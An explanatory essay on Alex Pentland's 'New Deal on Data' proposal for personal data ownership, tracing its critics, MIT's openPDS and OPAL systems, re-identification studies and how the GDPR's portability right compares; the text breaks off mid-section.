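# Alex Pentland's "New Deal on Data" and the ownership of personal data

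## The 2009 proposal: possession, control and disposal

The New Deal on Data is a proposal by Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about who should control personal data (information relating to an identified or identifiable living person). It would give individuals the rights to possess the data about them, control its use and dispose of it, and would add public policies that encourage the pooling of anonymous data on a large scale. Pentland came to the subject from wearable computing, where he concluded that the data about people mattered more than the device, as he recalled in *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data* (2012). He set out the proposal in about a page of *Reality Mining of Mobile Communications* (2009), a six-page chapter in a technology report of the World Economic Forum, the foundation that holds the annual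 Davos meeting of business and political leaders.

Pentland has given different dates for the idea. In a 2019 essay for BBVA OpenMind, he wrote that he had proposed the New Deal on Data in 2007. His July 2013 blog post, *Why I'm calling for a New Deal on Data*, mentioned five years of discussions with politicians and executives, which points to 2008. Stanford HAI (2024) also dates the start of his Davos sessions to 2008. The printed text came later. AFP's *Control needed over digital view of lives* (2009) reported the release of the Forum's report on 26 March 2009.

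The chapter also does not explain the name. Americans know the New Deal as Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, and the chapter's subtitle, "Toward a New Deal on Data", capitalises the words. But Pentland mentions neither Roosevelt nor the programme, and in the body of the text he uses lower case, for a "new deal" around privacy and data ownership. "Deal" probably means a bargain here. In 2012 Pentland described a literal bargain in which banks, telephone companies and medical companies, all heavily regulated, would give consumers control over their data and in return could make them offers for its use.

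### Reality mining

The chapter is mostly about "reality mining", a research method that uses statistical analysis of the small records left by phone calls, card payments and journeys to learn how people behave. Pentland calls these records digital breadcrumbs. His simplest example is road traffic. Phones in cars report GPS positions, which software turns into a minute-by-minute picture of the flow. Pentland wrote that analysts can use such data to predict congestion patterns days in advance and detect a jam hours before it becomes serious.

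A more ambitious example, from the United Kingdom, is a chart in the chapter that plots the diversity of communication in each region against an index of deprivation, which combines measures such as average income, access to health care and education. Pentland concluded that calling patterns can reveal "information ghettos" with serious social problems, and that governments could respond to them better than they can with census or survey data. However, he gives no correlation coefficient or error rate, and such a chart cannot show whether a narrow range of contacts causes poverty or results from it.

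A traffic planner or a welfare department needs no names for either purpose. But the raw data records where particular people went and whom they called, and the same chapter describes governments using it to track terrorists and advertisers using it to sort city dwellers by the places they frequent. Pentland also saw a reason to settle the terms early. He thought companies were giving away much of their network data because they had trouble extracting value from it, and he expected them to stop once analysis improved. He feared that companies might lock the data away from public use, or that a "big brother" government might use it while denying the public any means of checking its conclusions.

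### The text of the proposal

Pentland opens with an economic argument. He wants "open information markets", and he thinks that creating them has to start with making people the owners of the data about them. He bases his definition of ownership on what he calls Old English Common Law, the judge-made law from which English and American property rules descend. He takes three tenets from it: possession, use and disposal. He cites no case or treatise for them.

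Under the right of possession, a company should act as "a Swiss bank account for your data". The customer opens an account, anonymously if possible, and can remove the data at any time. Under the right of control, a person who dislikes how a company uses the data can remove all of it. The company may do nothing without an opt-in, and it must explain itself in plain language and regularly remind people that they can opt out. The right of disposal lets the owner destroy the data, or remove it and use it elsewhere.

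All three clauses include removal, so in practice the proposal comes close to a general right of exit. Pentland tentatively suggests that market mechanisms could win approval from most of the population by letting people give up data for money or services. He says new regulatory institutions are "certainly" necessary, but he asks what form they should take without answering.

Pentland calls ownership the minimal guideline and adds the principle that policies should encourage combining "massive amounts of anonymous data to promote the Common Good". Patterns of movement could help detect disease outbreaks early, protect the environment, improve public safety and measure whether government programmes work. Elsewhere in the chapter, he calls for enforcing anonymity and for analysing groups in preference to individuals.

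### One phone call

If Anna rings Ben from a tram stop and they talk for four minutes, her phone company stores a record of the call. *A planetary nervous system for social mining and collective awareness* (Giannotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2012), a research roadmap co-written by Pentland, describes such records as simple entries of position and duration, which operators use for billing and running the network. In this example, the record also holds the time and both telephone numbers.

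The proposal is clear about much of what Anna might want. If she asks for a list of her calls, her right of possession entitles her to it. An advertiser needs her opt-in before it can find out which tram stops she uses. If she changes operator, she can take her history with her.

These rights are harder to apply because the record is also about Ben. He too can ask for a copy. This does little harm, since copies are easy to make and he already knows that they spoke, though the copy could also reveal Anna's location. Their choices about the record's use can conflict. Suppose Anna opts in to a study of social networks and Ben refuses. Anna lacks the full control that the text promises her if his refusal is enough to keep the record out, and Ben lacks it if her consent is enough to let the record in. They may also disagree about disposal. Anna might want the record destroyed, while Ben might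 want it kept because it proves where he was at six o'clock. Pentland addresses a single "data owner" throughout and gives no rule for records that concern two people.

The phone company also has a claim to Anna's call records, because it cannot easily bill her for a call whose record she has removed. The 2009 text makes no exception for billing.

Warden, a developer who read the chapter that June, found Pentland's definition helpful but pointed out in *An implicit data bill of rights* that few services could export or delete data as it required. He gave the example of a user's list of Facebook friends, which nobody could save without breaking the site's terms of service. A list of friends, like the call record, is information about other people.

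### What "own" can mean here

A person who has a bicycle can keep others from using it, but a person who has a copy of their data can't keep a company from using its own copy. Yet the ordinary idea of property depends heavily on exclusion. Lazaro and Le Métayer (2015), reviewing the concept of control in data protection, describe an "exclusivity axiom" under which owners can prevent unwanted uses and are free to sell.

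Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023), in *Data Property*, propose a notion of possession that fits things with many copies, in which a person possesses data when they control at least one copy of it. Their main example is Kyle Goodwin, a sports videographer who lost his backup videos when the US government had the servers of the file-sharing site MegaUpload disconnected in 2012. On their theory, Goodwin could object to losing access, but data property law would give him no say over what somebody else did with another copy. In the phone call example, this gives Anna something like the first of Pentland's rights, security in the copy she has, but none of the second. It also protects the phone company's hold on its own copy, so a strict appeal to common-law possession tends to favour whoever already has the data.

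The law in force when Pentland wrote offered him little support. In *Privacy As Intellectual Property?*, Samuelson (2000) had summarised the traditional American view that nobody can own information as such. A patient whose doctor leaks a medical history may have a remedy under contract or privacy law, but not as the owner of the facts. In 2007 New York's highest court did allow a claim for conversion (the civil wrong of taking or destroying another person's goods) over purely electronic records, but Grimmelmann and Mulligan report that courts applying Texas and Wisconsin law declined to follow it.

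American scholars had been arguing since the 1990s over whether the law should change, though Pentland cites none of them. Samuelson set out the case for property rights in personal data before largely rejecting it. The case begins with a market failure, in which a company keeps all the gain from using the data while other people bear part of the loss. If the company had to buy the data, it might collect less, and individuals would receive some of the money. People also differ in how much they care about privacy, and a price would let each of them decide without a large government bureaucracy. Bergelson (2003), in *It's Personal But Is It Mine?*, added the moral argument that individuals have a stronger claim to the information than those who collect it. She wanted individuals to become its legal owners, with their rights balanced against those of collectors and the public.

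Samuelson's main objection concerned resale. The market for cars works well because buyers can resell them to anyone. But a person who sells data to one firm for one purpose may not want another firm to have it for a different purpose, and cannot judge at the first sale what later sales will be worth. She also noted that personal data is not scarce, though privacy has become so. Copyright and patents exist to encourage people to create things, whereas most personal data already exists. Those who regard privacy as a civil liberty may find a market in it as objectionable as a market in votes. She also doubted that proponents had thought enough about the mechanisms such a market would need. One who had was Kenneth Laudon, who in 1996 proposed local "information banks" that would take deposits of personal data, sell them in baskets on a national exchange and pass the proceeds back to depositors.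 Pentland's Swiss bank is a much less detailed proposal and lacks the exchange and the supervision.

Schwartz (2004), in *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data*, accepted much of this criticism but still thought that property could work. He defined property as an interest enforceable against the world, whereas a contract binds only its parties. He wanted this feature so that a restriction attached to the data would bind every later holder. A person could agree to a first transfer, but any further use or transfer by unaffiliated firms would need a new opt-in. His scheme also included a right of exit, fixed damages for abuse and institutions to police the market. Victor (2013), in *The EU General Data Protection Regulation*, saw another advantage in such proposals because courts could order a firm to stop, whereas ordinary liability would let it take the data and pay for the harm.

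Like Schwartz's model, Pentland's 2009 proposal has an opt-in and a right of exit, but it lacks the model's rule on resale and its remedy. Those two parts address Samuelson's objection to property rights in personal data, so without them her objection applies to Pentland's version almost unchanged.

*Beyond Data Ownership*, a later article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that property schemes magnify the weaknesses of consent, including its failure to cover data that companies infer. This criticism bears on reality mining itself, which relies on such inference. Pentland said in 2012 that if he can see some of a person's behaviour, he can infer the rest by comparing that person with the people around them. Someone who withholds every record they own can therefore still be fairly predictable from their friends' records.

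### Ownership of a copy

In the same 2012 talk, Pentland said that the ownership he had in mind "is not exactly the same as legal ownership". In his view, a telephone company perhaps has some right to use the data it collects, and may keep copies to deliver the services a customer has requested, but the individual has the final say over disposal. He accepted that when someone makes a purchase, the merchant has a right to the data too. He wanted to assign ownership to people to get data out of company "silos" and turn it into a personal asset that they could share for something in return.

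Giannotti and colleagues published a more exact version the same year. They reprint the three rights nearly word for word, but omit "All of it" from the second. They explain that individuals own and control a copy of the data about them, but not a corporation's internal data, so long as the corporation needs that data for legitimate operations and the individual knows about it. People could also withdraw their data at any time, or have it forgotten after a reasonable period.

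This settles most of the dispute between Anna and her phone company, which can keep the data it needs to bill her, but it doesn't clarify Ben's position. A right that covers only one's own copy still conflicts somewhat with a power to withdraw data from the provider, and much depends on who decides which operations are legitimate.

### Full control and the common pool

The harder problem is reconciling the three rights with the principle that Pentland added to them. If pooling requires an opt-in, the pool will contain only those who agreed, and they may differ from everyone else in the ways that matter. A map of deprivation based on willing participants could easily miss the places it was meant to show. If anonymous data needs no opt-in, people lose control of their data once somebody removes their names from it. Pentland does not say in the chapter which of these he intended. Removal raises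 a similar difficulty, because somebody can take Anna's calls out of a pool only if they can tell which calls are hers, and then the pool is not anonymous.

Pentland's emphasis has shifted between the two halves of the New Deal on Data, making data available and protecting citizens. His 2013 post defined it as guarantees that data for public goods is "readily available" while citizens have protection, with availability coming first. Nobody can guarantee this availability and also give each person an unrestricted veto. His examples have also changed. The 2009 chapter favours group-level analysis, but in 2012 Pentland wanted to stop influenza by tracking its spread from person to person, which requires data on each of them.

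One way to reconcile individual control of personal data with pooling is to separate the two. Spiekermann and Novotny (2015), in *A vision for global privacy bridges*, design a data market with one space where customers own and manage their personal information and another, open to everyone, that holds only anonymised data. Every record must be anonymised with the best available techniques to cross the "anonymity frontier" between them, so the design depends on how well anonymisation works. Spiekermann and Novotny concede that anyone with access to enough data could in theory re-identify people. They accept protection that is "good enough", reasoning that people lock their cars even though a thief can always break in.

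## Personal data as an asset class, and the systems built to test the idea

In his 2009 chapter, Pentland wanted companies to hold data as a Swiss bank holds money, but he did not explain why they would agree to. The World Economic Forum took up the question in 2010, when it launched the Rethinking Personal Data project with Pentland on its steering board. The first result was the Forum's *Personal Data: The Emergence of a New Asset Class* (2011), which it wrote with the consultancy Bain & Company.

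### What the Forum meant by an asset class

An asset class is ordinarily a category of things that people can hold and exchange for value, such as shares or property. The Forum never defined the term, but used it alongside a comparison of personal data with oil, borrowed from Meglena Kuneva, then the European consumer commissioner. It came closest to explaining the term with an analogy to money, in which people would keep their data in an account and manage and exchange it much as bank customers do with their balances. People would receive more compensation for giving others access, and companies that had been collecting data for free would have to start paying for it.

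The report includes a scenario set in 2018 in which Dianne, a mother of two, wears networked shoes that record how far she walks. Her health insurer rewards the walking with discounts on medicine and food, and shops give her coupons in exchange for some of her activity data, but nobody pays her cash.

The analogy with money fails when Dianne pays, because she keeps her data and the shop gets a copy. The Forum conceded in the same report that personal data is "difficult, if not impossible, to un-share". Its definition of personal data also covers more than an account could easily hold. It includes data that people volunteer (such as a social network profile), data that others observe (such as a phone's location), and data that companies infer (such as a credit score). An account could take copies of the first two, but a credit score would be useless to lenders if its subject could edit or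 withdraw it.

The Forum was more doubtful about ownership than Pentland had been. It pointed out that people do not own their criminal records or credit histories and that medical providers have to keep certain patient records. It expected financial, health and social data to get different degrees of protection. Its five recommendations were trials of systems designed around the user, international principles for sharing data, closer contact between regulators and companies, open technical standards, and a regular exchange of results. It did not recommend that lawmakers make people the owners of their data.

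### Who stood to gain

Most of the contributors the Forum thanked came from business, including AT&T, BT, France Telecom, MasterCard Advisors, Google and the credit bureau Equifax. It also thanked people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the office of the US Director of National Intelligence.

Phone companies and banks resented laws that, as the Forum described it, stopped established firms from exploiting their vast amounts of customer data but largely spared newer Internet services. The bargain that Pentland reported in 2012 addressed this grievance by giving the companies permission to make offers in return for customer control. He said it would get them "out of the regulator's pocket", give them a "white hat" and let them make money, "which is what they desperately want". He thought the main opponents were probably Facebook and Google, which had developed without regulation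 and naturally assumed that they controlled the data.

The bargain makes commercial sense, but Pentland did not name any company that had accepted it. He also had ties to the industry, having co-founded Sense Networks, a New York company that analysed location data from phones. In a July 2013 blog post, he wrote that he was working with the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica to make the New Deal on Data a reality. According to a note below the post, he had recently become a board adviser to Telefónica Dynamic Insights, its data analysis business. This does not make the proposal wrong, but it does mean that his report of "surprisingly little" opposition to individual control was based on discussions in which many participants expected to profit.

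### From collection to use

The Forum's second report, from May 2012, moved further away from ownership. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes its argument that several parties usually create personal data together, so rights in it are "generally shared rather than exclusive". This account fits Anna's phone call to Ben better than the 2009 text does, but it doesn't settle what should happen when they disagree.

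In 2013 the Forum changed the emphasis again. Rose, Dean and Kalapesi, writing for the Boston Consulting Group, explained the case made in that year's report. Under the usual practice, in which a company gives notice and the user clicks "I agree", the user can only accept or refuse, with very little understanding of what will happen to the data. They wanted rules about how organisations use data, and thought that relying on consent would mean missed opportunities. For example, they reported that publishing aggregated, anonymous results from Sweden's national register of heart attacks helped below-average hospitals improve their quality of care by 40 per cent.

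That September, participants at a Forum meeting in China took the same view. According to the World Economic Forum's *The New Data Commons* (2013), they considered traditional limits on collection too inflexible for big data, partly because data often becomes valuable in circumstances quite different from those in which it was collected.

The argument has some force, since nobody can give informed consent to a use that has not been invented yet. But it weakens Pentland's second right, under which a company may do nothing without an opt-in. If collection goes ahead anyway, someone other than the individual must decide which later uses are acceptable. Some participants also warned that any dataset would inevitably be misused to some degree. One of their ideas was to write permissions into the data itself, so that software could detect whether a transfer was allowed. That would be a technical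 version of the restriction on resale that Schwartz had wanted the law to impose.

### openPDS: sending the question to the data

Pentland's group at MIT tried to avoid much of the problem by letting services use data without collecting it. *openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014), which Pentland co-wrote, presents a personal data store, a repository that a person controls and that services can ask for data or answers. People can run the store on their own server or have a company host it. The paper adopts possession, use and disposal as its definition of ownership.

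The second part of the system, SafeAnswers, determines what leaves the store. Suppose Anna has an app that picks music to suit what she is doing. Ordinarily the app would copy her location and movement readings to the music company's servers and analyse them there. With openPDS, the process is different:

1. The music company writes a small program, called a module, that can choose a song. Before Anna installs it in her store, she sees which data it will read and some examples of the answers it will send back.
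2. When the app needs a song, it sends a request to her store.
3. The module runs inside the store, in a sealed-off environment, and reads only the data that Anna has authorised. It finds from the motion sensor that she is running and picks something fast.
4. The store checks the answer and sends the title of the song to the app.

The music company receives a song title but no sensor readings. But it wrote the module, so it may know that this song goes with running. If it gets a new request every four minutes, it can work out when Anna set off and when she stopped. De Montjoye and colleagues recognised this weakness. Harmless answers can reveal something sensitive when combined, and a dishonest app could send too many requests or combine its answers with those of another app. The store could add noise to its answers, but some services need exact ones. It could refuse suspicious requests,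 but a refusal can also reveal information. It holds only Anna's data, so it can't easily determine whether an answer is common or would single her out. The paper lists automatically checking what a module does among the unsolved problems.

The stores can work together to answer questions about groups. A company that wants to send out coupons might ask how many of its users are near a certain shop. Each store works out a yes or a no, and the stores then exchange cryptographically masked messages until they have a total. The company learns the total but not any individual's answer. In principle, this method could produce public statistics without first putting everyone's records in one place.

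A personal store does not affect the copies other organisations hold. Anna's phone company, for example, still has her call records. The paper also describes a "chicken-and-egg problem", in which users wait for compatible services and services wait for users. The researchers hoped that public concern after the 2013 revelations about government surveillance would help to solve this problem.

They had tried the system in a month-long study of people with conditions such as depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, along with a comparison group. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their comfort with the data collection at 4 on average and the importance of being able to delete data at 4.1. These ratings are encouraging, but they came from volunteers in a health study and are weak evidence of demand from the general public. The MIT Media Lab's *openPDS/ SaferAnswers* project page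 lists de Montjoye, Shmueli and their colleague Brian Sweatt as former research affiliates.

### What people in Trento charged

The larger test took place in and around Trento, in northern Italy, where Telecom Italia, Telefónica and the research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler ran a "living lab" that studied volunteers in their everyday lives. De Montjoye and colleagues report 70 participants, all young parents, whose phone data went into personal stores. The lab gave volunteers a smartphone and monthly credit, and they could have their data deleted.

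In *Money Walks*, Staiano, Oliver and colleagues (2014) used the lab to find out what people would charge for their data. Sixty volunteers aged 28 to 44 took part for six weeks in late 2013. Each day they received up to four questions about items of data from the previous day, such as their presence at a particular address at 23:56 or the fact that they had made and received eight calls. For each item they could name a price or refuse to sell.

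The researchers used a reverse second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder sells and receives the second-lowest bid. If three people ask for €1, €2 and €5, the person asking €1 sells for €2. Since another person's bid sets the payment, sellers gain nothing by asking for more than their data is worth to them, and they might lose the sale. At the end, the volunteers also put a price on all six weeks of their data in anonymised or aggregated form.

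| Type of data | Median bid for one daily item | Median price for six weeks of data | Share who refused to sell the six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | €3 | €22.50 | 16.7% |
| Communications | €2 | €15 | 3.3% |
| Apps | €2 | €20 | 0% |
| Photos (number and time only) | €1 | €5 | 8.3% |

Location was the most expensive category and the one people most often refused to sell. Its mean price for the six weeks was €588, far above the median, because a few people asked for very large sums. People who travelled further each day tended to ask for more. Bids also rose on a public holiday and on a day of violent winds, so people can value the same kind of data more when it comes from an unusual day.

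The volunteers earned much less than these figures suggest. The lab ran 596 auctions and paid €262 in Amazon vouchers, an average of about 44 cents per auction. Only 29 people won anything, and they received about €9 each. When the researchers switched from weekly to daily auctions, giving people more chances to win, bids fell in every category, so the prices depended partly on the rules. The prices also came from a small group of parents recruited through their acquaintances, and the only buyer was a research lab, so they are weak evidence of what an advertiser would pay.

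The gap between the prices people asked for single items and for six weeks of data is more useful for judging the asset-class idea. Staiano and colleagues suspected that people asked for more at the end because seeing their data in charts and on a map had shown them how much it revealed about their habits. A buyer would therefore do better to buy the data in small pieces and combine them, and a seller to sell in bulk. An account in which people approved sales one at a time, as the bank analogy suggests, would favour the buyer.

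The volunteers also ranked five possible guardians of their data. Almost all put themselves first, followed a long way behind by banks, phone companies, the government and insurers. The ranking supports the idea of a data store that people run themselves. It is less helpful to the phone companies that co-sponsored the lab and would have continued to hold the data under Pentland's bargain.

### Four points

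The 2009 proposal's common-good principle, which called for pooling anonymous data, depends on whether the data can be made anonymous. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) examined fifteen months of phone location records for 1.5 million people. The Journalist's Resource reports that the records came from a small European country. The researchers defined a point as an hour and a place, and located the place only to the area around a phone mast. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people.

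Making the records coarser did little to reduce their uniqueness. The researchers found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so records ten times coarser would still be about 79 per cent as unique (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

In *Unique in the shopping mall*, De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, including Pentland, (2015) analysed three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data had no names or account numbers. For each person, the researchers picked a few purchases at random and counted the person as re-identified if no one else in the data had made all of them. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to re-identify 90 per cent of the people.

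Their example is a man called Scott. Someone who knows he went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant the next day finds only one matching customer in the data, and can then see everything else Scott bought. When the researchers grouped the shops into clusters of 350, widened each date to 15 days and used approximate prices, four purchases singled out fewer than 15 per cent of people. With ten purchases, the figure was back above 80 per cent.

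Critics replied that the study had measured whether records were unique, which falls short of re-identification. The supplement to *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2015) called the researchers' measure, "unicity", a new word for uniqueness. A unique record still has no name on it. To link one to Scott, the searcher must already know several of Scott's purchases and that Scott is in the data. If the records cover only some of a country's shoppers, the one match could be somebody else who visited the same bakery and restaurant. The study also tested only the removal of names and the blurring of details, so its results don't show that stronger methods of anonymisation would fail.

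An employer, a spouse or a bank could easily know four places where someone has been, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75 per cent of frequent phone users in Shenzhen, China. Adding more people to a dataset does not solve the problem. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* gives 22 per cent as its lowest estimate of the risk, whereas the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts no more than 5 per cent. Removing names from phone or card records is therefore not enough to anonymise the data pool that Pentland proposed in 2009.

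### From Data for Development to Open Algorithms

Pentland had meanwhile helped to organise a real pool of data. For the Data for Development challenge, the phone company Orange released anonymised and aggregated records from Ivory Coast to researchers. Leach reports in *From Beavers to Smart Cars to Ivory Coast with Sandy Pentland* that groups at 86 universities worked on the records. One group found that a few additional bus routes could improve public transport by 10 per cent. Another used the data to direct campaigns against HIV along previously unknown paths of transmission.

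Pentland saw the project as half of a two-tier system, in which a commons of anonymised data would be freely available and people would keep control of the rest in personal data stores. The safety of the first tier is disputed. Leach quotes Elizabeth Bruce of MIT, who wrote that several groups had looked for a way to re-identify people and none had found one. Bruce credited the way the data was processed and a contract that restricted its use. But *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* reports that the computer scientists Sharad and Danezis analysed the challenge's anonymisation and found it inadequate. A contract binds only the researchers who sign it, so it can't protect records that leak to anyone else.

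Anonymity also doesn't prevent harm to groups. Ivory Coast had recently been through a war, and Pentland said the data could show "which side is right" and expected this to cause problems. Such a finding could endanger a community without identifying any of its members.

The later Open Algorithms project, or OPAL, leaves the records with the company and sends approved code to the company's system. If a statistics office wants to know how many people travel between two districts, a program counts the journeys inside the phone company's system and returns the total. The public can inspect the code. In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, Pentland wrote that the project arose because one-off data challenges and confidentiality agreements could not be scaled up and did not deal adequately with privacy.

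OPAL works like SafeAnswers, but it uses the records of millions of people on a company's machines instead of one person's data in their own store. It has a similar weakness. If one query counts 41 people in a village and another counts 40 after leaving out a single street, the difference may describe one resident. OPAL therefore needs limits on which questions people can ask, as well as approval of the code.

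It also changes who is in control. Pentland described OPAL as a way for "stakeholders" to decide together what data is used, for what purpose and by whom, and compared this to a social contract. His description includes no way for Anna to opt in or to remove her calls. An advisory board might protect her better than a consent form she never reads, but it is a collective safeguard and gives her none of the three rights she would have under the 2009 proposal.

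OPAL's first pilots were in Senegal and Colombia, with support from both countries' statistical offices and major local phone companies. Orange, the World Bank and the French development agency also backed the work. When Pentland wrote about the pilots in 2019, the organisers had held local workshops but were still setting up an advisory board. He gave no results from either country.

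## Data portability in European law and Pentland's claim of influence

While Pentland's group was building openPDS and OPAL, the European Union was replacing its data protection law with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 20 gives people a right to take their data from one service to another, much as Pentland had proposed in 2009. Pentland has claimed part of the credit for the law.

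### The claim

The earliest version of Pentland's claim dates from August 2012, in the talk where he described the bargain with banks and phone companies. He said that the Forum sessions on data ownership had ended "pretty successfully". According to him, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who had been part of the group, put forward a "Consumer Data Bill of Rights", and the EU's justice commissioner declared a version of the New Deal on Data to be "a basic human right".

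The GDPR was only a draft at that point. By 2019 Pentland was claiming to have influenced the law itself. In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, he wrote that the research and experiments he had led for the Forum's discussions "shaped" both the American bill of rights and the EU's data protection laws, and were now helping China settle its own policies. During the Covid-19 pandemic he told an Edinburgh data initiative, in an interview published as DDI's *Time to take back control of our data*, that significant figures had accepted the idea, "which led to what became GDPR in Europe". His current staff biography, the MIT Media Lab's *Alex 'Sandy' Pentland*, also says that he co-led the Davos discussion that "led to" the GDPR.

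### What the 2012 version gets wrong

The American document exists under a slightly different name, the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which President Obama presented on 23 February 2012 in the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012). The FTC's chairman may have argued for the document, but he didn't issue it, and the FTC's main role in it was to enforce codes of conduct that companies chose to adopt. The White House paper grew out of a Commerce Department green paper of December 2010, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Announces New Privacy Framework Including Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights*. The White House described the document's seven rights as an application of the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of privacy rules that dates from the 1970s.

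It overlaps only partly with Pentland's proposal. The full text, which CNNMoney (2012) printed, includes control over what companies collect and how they use it, access to data "in usable formats" and an opportunity to request deletion. It does not make anyone the owner of data or mention moving data to a competitor. It also asks companies to collect only what they need and to dispose of it or de-identify it afterwards, which would leave less data for the common pool. Congress never enacted it.

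The European half of the claim is weaker. Data protection was already a fundamental right under Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which was proclaimed in 2000 and became binding in December 2009, two months before Viviane Reding took office as justice commissioner. Article 8 also gives people a right to see and correct data collected about them. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 already let people refuse direct marketing and have unlawfully processed data erased, as shown in the Council of the European Union's *Comparative table* (2012) of the directive and the draft GDPR. Pentland may have been thinking of the draft itself, which Reding's department published in January 2012 and which added portability to these older rights.

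### How Article 20 came about

Phone users had a form of portability before anyone proposed it for data in general. *Data portability and regulation of digital markets* (Borghi, 2019) recounts how a 2002 EU directive harmonised national rules that let customers keep their number when they changed operator. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2012) later cited these rules as proof that the right to portability "already exists under EU law".

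Web developers took up the idea in 2007. That September, Joseph Smarr, Marc Canter, Robert Scoble and Michael Arrington published "A Bill of Rights for Users of the Social Web", claiming that users should own their personal information, control who received it and be free to give other sites access to it. The DataPortability Project started two months later, and Google and Facebook joined it in January 2008. The three claims resemble Pentland's three rights and were published eighteen months before his chapter.

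The European Commission opened its review of the 1995 directive with a conference in May 2009. Its *A comprehensive approach on personal data protection in the European Union* (2010), published in November 2010, reported queries from people who could not get their own pictures back from online services. It proposed an explicit right to withdraw data, such as photos or "a list of friends", and transfer them to another service. Warden had also used the example of a friends list in June 2009. BEUC (2011) supported the proposed right in its reply.

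Article 18 of the draft regulation, which the Commission published in January 2012, had three parts:

1. People could obtain a copy of their data in a commonly used electronic format, but only if the company already processed the data in such a format.
2. They could transfer data they had provided to another service without hindrance, if the company had been processing it under their consent or a contract.
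3. The Commission could specify the format and the technical standards for transfers.

Several governments objected. Borghi reports that they worried about companies' trade secrets and intellectual property, and that some thought the subject belonged in competition or consumer law. In March 2014 the European Parliament dropped the word "portability" and merged the right into the general right of access. The final regulation made it a separate right again, as Article 20, and removed the condition about the company's existing format. It also added a clause protecting "the rights and freedoms of others" and left technical standards to the market.

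### The evidence for influence

Pentland's proposal and the GDPR share ideas, but access, deletion and consent were in European law well before 2009, so their presence in the GDPR is not evidence that he influenced it. Portability is the best candidate for his influence because it was new to general data protection law. However, the phone rules and the campaigns of 2007 were closer models for it than Pentland's chapter, which never used the word "portability".

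It is also plausible that European officials took part in the World Economic Forum's discussions, as Pentland's accounts imply. The Forum took ideas from Europe too. Its 2011 report on personal data borrowed a remark about oil that Meglena Kuneva had made in March 2009, the month Pentland's chapter appeared.

This is not enough to show that one led to the other, and the dates only partly support the claim. The chapter came out two months before the Commission opened its review. But the World Economic Forum did not launch its Rethinking Personal Data project until 2010, according to its *Three New Reports on Personal Data Focus on Trust, Privacy and Framework* (2014). It published its report on personal data as an asset class on 17 February 2011, three months after the Commission had proposed portability. Any influence on that proposal would have had to come from the chapter itself or from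 earlier conversations.

The Commission's own account of the preparations does not mention the Forum. The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)11* (EU Monitor, 2012), which accompanied the draft, lists conferences, workshops, a roundtable with Reding and two public consultations that drew 168 and 305 responses. It names outside models for other articles, including an international resolution agreed in Madrid for the article on transparency, but none for portability. The introduction and procedural chapter of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) name two external studies, by GHK Consulting and Trilateral Research, but mention neither Pentland nor the Forum.

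These omissions don't rule out an influential conversation at Davos, since officials rarely list such conversations. Still, Pentland and his employer are the main sources for the claim. Osano, a software company, writes in *Who is Alex Pentland* that he "is credited with" influencing the drafting, but doesn't name anyone who gives him that credit. No known independent source confirms that the Davos discussions led to the GDPR. The evidence supports the smaller claim that Pentland helped run one of several discussions in which regulators and companies considered similar ideas.

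### The proposal and the regulation compared

| | Pentland's 2009 proposal | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a copy | Possession, with removal at any time | Article 15: a copy of the personal data a company holds |
| Permission | Opt-in for any use | Article 6: consent or one of five other legal grounds |
| Stopping a use | Remove the data | Article 7: withdraw consent; Article 21: object to some other uses |
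| Deletion | The owner may destroy the data | Article 17: erasure on certain grounds, with exceptions |
| Moving data | Take it and use it elsewhere | Article 20: receive it and transfer it to another service |
| Anonymous data | Combine it for the common good | Outside the regulation |

The largest difference is in permission. Anna's phone company doesn't need her to opt in before it keeps the records it uses to bill her, because it is performing a contract. It can keep some of them longer to comply with tax law. It may also be able to search them for signs of fraud under its "legitimate interests", a flexible category that requires it to weigh its own interests against hers. She can end any use that relies on her consent by withdrawing it. She can also object to a use that relies on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. Under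 the 1995 directive, the person objecting had to show compelling reasons. If the company uses her data for direct marketing, it must always stop when she objects.

Anna's power to delete has similar limits. She can demand erasure if the company no longer needs the data, if she has withdrawn her consent and the company has no other legal ground for processing it, or if the processing was unlawful. The company can refuse if the law requires it to keep the records, and there are exceptions for public health and research. This right is much narrower than the unconditional one in the 2009 chapter, but it deals with the unpaid phone bill, which the chapter left out.

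The regulation also partly settles what happens to Ben. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in April 2017 allow Anna to move records that mention him. Diker Vanberg explains in *The Right to Data Portability in the GDPR* that the company receiving the records may use Ben's details to provide Anna's service but not to send him advertising. The guidelines cover only transfers, so they don't settle the matter if Anna wants the original record destroyed and Ben wants it kept.

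Pentland left open whether the common pool of anonymous data would need people to opt in. Under the GDPR it would not, because the regulation doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. But the test for anonymity is strict, and a record is still personal if the company or anyone else could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A file of individual movements without names could easily fail this test, because a few points are enough to single a person out. A table of how many people travelled between two districts would be more likely to pass. The regulation permits such a pool but doesn't require companies to contribute to it, so most of this half of the New Deal on Data has no counterpart in the GDPR.

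### A listening history and a taste profile

Article 20 covers only data that a person has "provided" to a company. Suppose Anna has used a music service for five years and wants to move to a competitor. She clearly provided the account details she typed in and the playlists she made, but the service itself recorded her listening history as she played each song.

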